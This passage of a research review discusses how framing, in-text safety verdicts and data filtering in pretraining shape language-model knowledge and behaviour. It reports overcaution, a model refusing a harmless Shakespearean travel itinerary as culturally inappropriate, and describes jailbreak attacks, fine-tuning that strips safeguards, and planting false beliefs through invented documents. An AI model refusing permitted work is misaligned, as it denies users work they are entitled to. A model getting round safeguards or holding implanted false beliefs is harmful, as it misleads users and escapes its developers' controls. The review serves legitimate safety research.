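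The rate for the prose descriptions was twice the baseline, but that is probably 10 answers against 5, which is not a significant difference either. The gap of 43 points between prose and warned code is much too large to be due to chance, but the prose contained no code, so the two differed in content as well as framing. Removing the operational detail made a clear difference, but the warning may have had no effect.

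The model trained on insecure code with warnings reproduced the warning in every answer. It had apparently learned that a label such as "DO NOT USE" comes before insecure code, and it wrote both. Examples that followed each warning with a corrected version of the code might have taught it something more useful.

Enkhbayar explains the result by arguing that models represent describing a flaw and committing one in the same way. The evidence is that certain internal features were active whether or not the insecure code came with a warning. But the code was present in both cases, so some overlap is to be expected. The analysis also used a different model, Gemma 2 2B.

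### Disclaimers on false documents

Warnings worked little better when the documents made factual claims. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make models accept false claims by fine-tuning them on invented documents. In most experiments, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 documents about a single claim and the same number of ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from plausible ones, such as that a golfer had turned down a move to a rival tour, to absurd ones, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

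The team then began every document with a disclaimer that the text was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also identified which parts were untrue. Both versions made models less likely to accept the absurd claims but had little or no effect on the plausible ones. When the researchers asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily detected the disclaimers and identified the documents as false, but they evidently did not apply that ability while learning.

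Moving the disclaimer into invented conversations between a user and an assistant did not help with plausible claims either. The conversations did work when they began with a system prompt, an instruction telling the model that the claims were false and that it had to pretend otherwise. After training on these conversations, the model did not accept the claims when the instruction was removed. The same instruction at the top of a document weakened acceptance but did not reliably prevent it.

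Slocum and colleagues also varied how credible the documents looked. It made no difference whether the people and institutions in them were famous, fictional or missing. Replacing technical language with everyday wording somewhat reduced acceptance on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

These disclaimers were a weak form of framing, because each was a single notice followed by about 500 tokens of confident assertion. A fact-checker who explains why a rumour is false gives a model much more to learn from. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the effect of labels, but much weaker evidence about the effect of text that is critical throughout.

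### Safety verdicts inside the text

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li and colleagues add judgements much more often and train the model to act on them. Their method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, divides each document into segments of up to about 100 words and inserts a verdict from a small classifier, Qwen3Guard, directly after each one. The verdict is either "Safe" or "Unsafe", and an unsafe verdict includes a category such as violence. An end-of-text marker follows each unsafe verdict, so the model learns to stop there.

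The original words stay in place, as they did with Enkhbayar's warnings, but each verdict is linked to an action. Instruction tuning then uses the same format, starting with a verdict on the user's request. If an attacker tricks the finished model into beginning a harmful answer, the model can write part of a segment, label it unsafe and stop.

Li and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and added the verdicts at different stages. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests under the two attacks that the team also tried on SafeLM. The optimised-string attack used requests from AdvBench, a standard test set.

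| Where the verdicts appeared | Attacker starts the answer | Optimised string |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| Instruction tuning only | 17.7% | 7.4% |
| Both | 7.5% | 1.6% |

Most of the improvement came from instruction tuning. Verdicts in pretraining gave no protection here unless the later training used them too. Before any instruction tuning, though, they had reduced harmful completions from 9.9% to 2.9%. Pretraining on the verdicts also helped the finished model recognise unsafe answers. It caught 91.2% of them, compared with 80.4% for the model that saw verdicts only during instruction tuning.

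SafeLM has the same architecture and size as the model with verdicts, but it did worse under every attack in the study. It also followed instructions less well, scoring 13.1% on a standard test against 28.1%. It refused to write a travel itinerary for Japan in a Shakespearean style, partly on the grounds that the style was not "culturally appropriate". SafeLM did better on general knowledge, 51.7% to 46.8%, probably because it had trained on about six times as much text.

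On a combined set of safety tests, Qwen3Guard recognised 91.3% of unsafe answers, while SafeLM's released classifier recognised 70.2%. Differences in pretraining data, instruction tuning and label quality may each explain part of the gap.

The protection also depends on who controls the model. In the fine-tuning tests, Li and colleagues assumed that a company could mix about 30 of its own examples into a customer's data and make every answer begin with a verdict. Someone who downloads the model can skip both measures. Without them, the attack success rate after fine-tuning on harmful examples rose from 7.0% to 79.5%.

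### A synthetic medical world

Li and colleagues also built MedSafetyWorld, an artificial setting in which they could decide exactly what was harmful. It contains 10,000 invented compounds and 1,500 safe and unsafe health outcomes. A text goes either forwards, from a compound to its effect, or backwards, from an outcome to a compound that causes it. Only backward texts about unsafe outcomes count as harmful. Naming a drug when someone asks for one that causes heart failure helps a poisoner, whereas stating that a particular drug causes heart failure is a useful warning.

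The two statements contain the same fact. The team trained 135-million-parameter models on differently treated versions of this world, then attacked them by either supplying the start of an answer or fine-tuning them on harmless data. An attack counted as successful only if the model named a correct compound.

| Treatment of the training text | Attacker starts the answer | After harmless fine-tuning |
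|---|---|---|
| Remove harmful texts | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewrite harmful texts to call the outcome dangerous | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Remove every text about an unsafe outcome | Near zero | Near zero |
| Remove harmful texts and add verdicts | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Removing the harmful texts was not enough, because the model could work backwards from the warnings. Rewriting them was worse, because the new versions described the outcome as dangerous but presumably still connected it to the compound, which gave the model more of the information an attacker wanted. In contrast, SafeLM's rewritten pages lowered its attack success rate. However, SafeLM's rewriting often dropped details, and its safety tests measured compliance instead of checking for one correct fact.

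Removing every mention of an unsafe outcome worked against both attacks but cut accuracy on permitted questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. Much of that loss may come from missing information rather than a general decline in ability, because some permitted questions were about which compounds have dangerous effects, and the model's training text contained nothing about such effects. If those questions were a third of the test and the model missed all of them, accuracy would fall to about 49% with no other loss. That would still be a serious loss for anyone who wanted to know whether two medicines were safe together.

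Adding verdicts preserved accuracy, at 75.0%. It mattered here that the verdicts were in the pretraining text, because when they appeared only in later training, an attacker who began the answer with a false "safe" marker succeeded 44.2% of the time. The models were very small and read sentences built from templates, so the exact rates are a poor guide to results on real medical text. But the experiment does show how a model can learn a dangerous answer from texts that each look acceptable.

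### Does framing affect behaviour more than knowledge?

These results would be easier to reconcile if framing affected what a model tends to do more than what it knows. *Deep Ignorance* makes a similar distinction for filtering.

Models trained on insecure code with an innocent explanation could still write such code but mostly did not misbehave more broadly. Models still learned plausible false claims despite disclaimers, and calling an outcome dangerous did not hide which compound caused it. Safety verdicts changed whether a model continued a harmful answer, but fine-tuning could undo this.

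Enkhbayar's result does not fit so well. Nobody asked the model for insecure code in those tests, so they measured its default tendency. The warnings should have reduced that tendency noticeably, but there were too few prompts to tell whether they did. The pretend instruction fits poorly for the opposite reason, since it stopped models from accepting a fact. GPT-4.1's 7.1% rate of misaligned answers suggests that framing can hide a tendency without removing it.

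More of the results fit a narrower explanation, in which a model usually learns to repeat what it reads and framing affects how far that behaviour generalises. With the educational request, the model learned to write bad code but did not begin to misbehave more generally. Enkhbayar tested only whether models repeated the code, not whether the warnings prevented wider misbehaviour.

The successful frames (the teacher's request, the line about an evil assistant and the instruction to pretend) also gave a reason for the assistant's behaviour, whereas the warnings and disclaimers only commented on the text. Web pages rarely contain an assistant whose behaviour needs explaining, so the most encouraging results may be the least relevant to pretraining.

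### An experiment that could decide

Minder and colleagues addressed the pretraining question more directly by inserting critical comments into otherwise unchanged documents, but the comments also added a larger model's reasoning. A cleaner experiment would vary framing and operational detail separately while keeping the amount and source of the text the same.

Researchers could start with invented facts, as in MedSafetyWorld, so that no model could learn them elsewhere and nobody could misuse them. One writer, human or machine, would produce four versions of each document, all the same length. Two would include a complete procedure and two would leave it out. Within each pair, one version would endorse the act and the other would criticise it throughout. Separate models would train on the same web corpus, each with a different set of versions mixed in, and a control model would train on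 the corpus with unrelated text added instead. An extra set of endorsing documents with a disclaimer at the top would test whether a disclaimer has the same effect as criticism throughout the text.

Researchers would then give all the models the same instruction tuning and test them in two ways. They would measure knowledge by asking for the procedure directly, and again after fine-tuning the models to reveal it. They would measure tendencies by asking unrelated questions and checking whether the models recommended harmful acts. Some prompts should resemble the training documents, since misbehaviour may appear only in response to such prompts.

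If framing affects only tendencies, models trained on a procedure should recall it equally well whether the writer praised or condemned it, and models trained on endorsements should behave worse. If critical framing also made the procedure harder to recover, it would protect against more than these experiments suggest. If endorsement made no difference to behaviour, there would be little reason to score it in pretraining data. To avoid mistaking an imprecise result for proof that framing has no effect, the researchers would need to decide in advance how small a difference counts as none and train each model several times.

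## When should content count against a document whatever its framing?

A sober scientific paper can contain the same hazardous procedure as a manual written for attackers. The paper may well be more useful to an attacker, because researchers tested the method and reviewers checked it. A rubric that gives credit for a neutral tone or an educational purpose would then raise the scores of the documents a developer has most reason to remove.

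The experiments on framing support this argument. In the invented medical world, attackers recovered dangerous answers more often when researchers had rewritten the harmful texts as warnings instead of deleting them. Disclaimers did little to stop models from learning plausible false claims.

The argument is about what a page would enable readers to do rather than its subject, so it is not a reason to remove a history of chemical warfare that leaves out the methods.

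### Removing hazardous knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* filtered out biology that could help with weapons and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the remaining text. The filter first flagged every document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms. One version removed all of them. Another ran a classifier on the flagged documents from the final stage of pretraining, which included more scientific text, and of these removed only the ones classified as hazardous.

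To train the classifier, the team had a language model rewrite hazardous papers as articles, lectures and exams, and gave the new versions the same label as the originals. They did this so that the classifier would work on more than scientific papers, but it also trained the classifier to treat hazardous content as hazardous however it is presented.

The table shows the share of documents removed in each stage and the models' scores on three tests. Guessing would score 25% on each.

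| Filter | Removed, main stage | Removed, final stage | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Word list only | 8.4% | 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Word list, with classifier in final stage | 8.4% | 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filtered models did little or no better than guessing when the options were hidden, but they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing when the options were shown, perhaps because the wording of the options still gave hints. The classifier saved almost half of the flagged documents in the final stage without clearly weakening the protection.

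Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove documents containing hazardous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of such knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, and scores on harmless subjects did not fall significantly. The team describes the drop in accuracy as a 33% reduction because they count only the model's margin above the 25% expected from guessing. But the unfiltered model scored so close to chance that the test could not show much of a loss. They do not report what share of the data they removed.

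They also found that a classifier can score well on a test set and still fail on real data. A large model following written criteria was their best classifier on test documents generated by versions of the same model. But when they added it as a second check on real pretraining data, the filter stopped working, and hazardous knowledge rose slightly. They suggest that the real documents differed too much from the generated ones, and that examples may convey the definition of harm better than a prompt.

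Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents. This method can remove one paragraph about malaria from a travel article and keep the rest. Their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities, so the researchers filtered medical content as a harmless stand-in and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. One version left the medical words visible but did not train the model to predict them, and a stricter version replaced them with a placeholder. The classifier checked only whether a word was medical, so framing played no part.

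With the stricter version of token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering reduced scores on two medical exams to roughly chance. Rathi and Radford also compared the two methods on smaller models, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Token filtering consistently did less damage to the models' ability in biology for the same loss of medical ability.

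Some companies already filter this kind of knowledge. OpenAI said it filtered the pretraining data of a downloadable model, especially for "hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (Fortune, 2025). Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told the magazine that the large companies reveal very little about such work.

### Putting the knowledge back

Benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore hazardous knowledge in the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard added after pretraining that disrupts a model's internal activity on harmful subjects. The filtered models also resisted deliberate fine-tuning on hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining could resist.

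*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attacker with suitable data could still reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than $100. The *Deep Ignorance* team expects the data to be the main obstacle. The datasets and tests the team borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they contain only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

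Maiwald and colleagues tested models that learn from protein sequences instead of prose. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting such proteins but hardly affected their predictions for others. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost ability for under $80, even in the largest model. Protein sequences have no tone or purpose, so the experiments show the effect of removing content separately from any effect of framing. But most of the relevant sequences are public, so an attacker would not have to create the data.

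In the medical experiment, the largest model needed 13 times as many tokens to recover from strict token filtering as from unlearning, a method meant to erase knowledge after pretraining. Recovering from document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as recovering from unlearning, a much smaller advantage than in *Deep Ignorance*. One likely reason is that medicine appears in small amounts almost everywhere, while knowledge of weapons biology is concentrated in relatively few papers.

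Developers can also train a model to become worse at predicting a subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated this training with ordinary pretraining on a filtered corpus, again using medicine as the stand-in. Their one-billion-parameter model then needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning to match an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone did.

### What removal costs

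The word list in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of hazardous documents in a mixed test set, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Used alone, it removed about 34 million documents from the main stage of pretraining. Even with the classifier's review, the filter removed a paper on the causes of Crohn's disease, a report on oil prices during the pandemic and an encyclopedia article about a cancelled basketball tournament.

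Average scores on general benchmarks measure this loss poorly, since few questions concern public health or infectious disease. Chen and colleagues found that chemistry and biology suffered most when their filter was too aggressive. Filtered models may also answer badly instead of admitting ignorance. One model trained without medical text listed cancer and heart disease among the possible causes of dry lips. A similarly bad answer about drug combinations could be dangerous.

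Another objection is that a user can supply the missing knowledge later. *Deep Ignorance* reports that filtered models answered questions about a relevant passage well when it was included in the prompt. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text. The paper points out that a person who can find a hazardous passage could also read it without the model. This only partly answers the objection, because a model might explain a paper that the person could not follow alone. A company that controls access to its model could even make use of the weakness by giving trusted researchers a database that other users can't reach.

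Filtering might also leave a model unable to recognise a dangerous question. Rathi and Radford tested this by teaching their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with strict token filtering refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary ones. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

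They suggest that the token-filtered model only had to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who removed both subjects would therefore find it hard to teach the model to discuss one and refuse the other.

### Why toxic language is different

The best-known argument for keeping bad data comes from an experiment in which Li and colleagues added 4chan posts to clean pretraining text. The table shows how toxic the models' writing was on one test, scored from 0 to 100. Steering means adjusting a model's internal activity as it writes, and preference training teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones.

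| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan posts | 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Strong steering gave the model trained on 4chan posts the lowest toxicity score but made it noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Weak steering harmed its predictions little and still left it less toxic on this test than the clean model with strong steering. Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on few toxic examples mixes its representation of toxicity with unrelated ideas, so suppressing toxicity disturbs those ideas too.

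The benefit was less clear against optimised attack strings. With strong steering, attacks succeeded on 38.5% of 200 harmful requests for the model trained on 4chan posts and 46% for the clean model. The difference of 15 requests could be due to chance.

These results are about abusive language, not technical knowledge. Adding hazardous papers to a corpus for the same reason might help the model recognise dangerous questions, but it would also teach the model the answers. Anyone who could download the model could remove the steering.

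*Deep Ignorance* looked for the same difference in two small models from the SafeLM project, one trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text and the other on unfiltered data. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts that included examples of compliance. This supports the paper's claim that filtering works better against specific knowledge than against a general tendency, although the models were small and the two projects used different filters.

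### Dividing subjects by the source of harm

This evidence suggests giving framing and content different weight depending on how a subject causes harm.

| Subject | Main source of harm | What should carry most weight |
|---|---|---|
| Hatred, harassment, praise of violence | Attitude | Framing |
| Drugs | Both | Endorsement and operational detail, scored separately |
| Conventional weapons | Both | The same, with a stricter limit on detail |
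| Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | Rare technical knowledge | Content, whatever the tone |

Even if framing carries weight, the 4chan results are a reason to keep some hateful pages, perhaps with tags or critical comments. Careful reporting and criticism should stay in any case.

In the last row, rarity matters as well as severity. If only a few documents contain the knowledge, a developer can remove it without losing much else. In one of the protein models, excluding 0.11% of the training entries had nearly two-thirds of the effect of excluding 4.8%. Facts about common drugs or how a rifle works appear on so many pages that removing them would mean losing more other material and would probably achieve less. For those subjects, limiting operational detail is more practical than trying to remove the knowledge entirely.

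A historian's book might reprint and criticize an extremist's manifesto that includes instructions for a weapon. The criticism is a good reason to keep the manifesto's opinions, but it doesn't make the instructions safe. Token-level filtering could remove the instructions and keep the rest of the book.

Software security doesn't fit any of the rows. The knowledge is technical but widely available, and defenders need it as much as attackers do. It probably belongs with drugs and conventional weapons, which would mean keeping explanations of a flaw and removing complete tools for attacking a particular system. False medical claims are also hard to place. Their harm comes from people believing them, so framing should matter, but a page that refutes a rumour at length deserves more credit than one that only labels it false.

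The hardest case is a careful paper on vaccine development that includes methods useful for making a weapon. Under this division, the paper would be removed despite its purpose, and many biologists would object. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a way to confine such knowledge to separable parts of a model instead. A developer could then give trusted users the full model and everyone else a reduced one. In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the reduced version closely matched a model trained on filtered data.

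*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) keeps the knowledge in the model but trains the model to refuse unless the company's own software inserts a special token. The paper acknowledges that someone could get around this control. Anyone who downloads the model could insert the token, so the method suits companies that keep their models on their own servers.

Other critics would reject the last row because of who draws it up. *Position* (2026), which argues that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a censor's toolkit, warns that the same filters can suppress historical events or unwanted viewpoints. Filtering a public dataset can also affect the models of other developers who don't know about the change. A narrow list of subjects and outside review would reduce this danger, but reviewers would need to see what the filter removed. The *Deep Ignorance* team released its code and models but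 withheld all but a few samples of the removed documents as a precaution.
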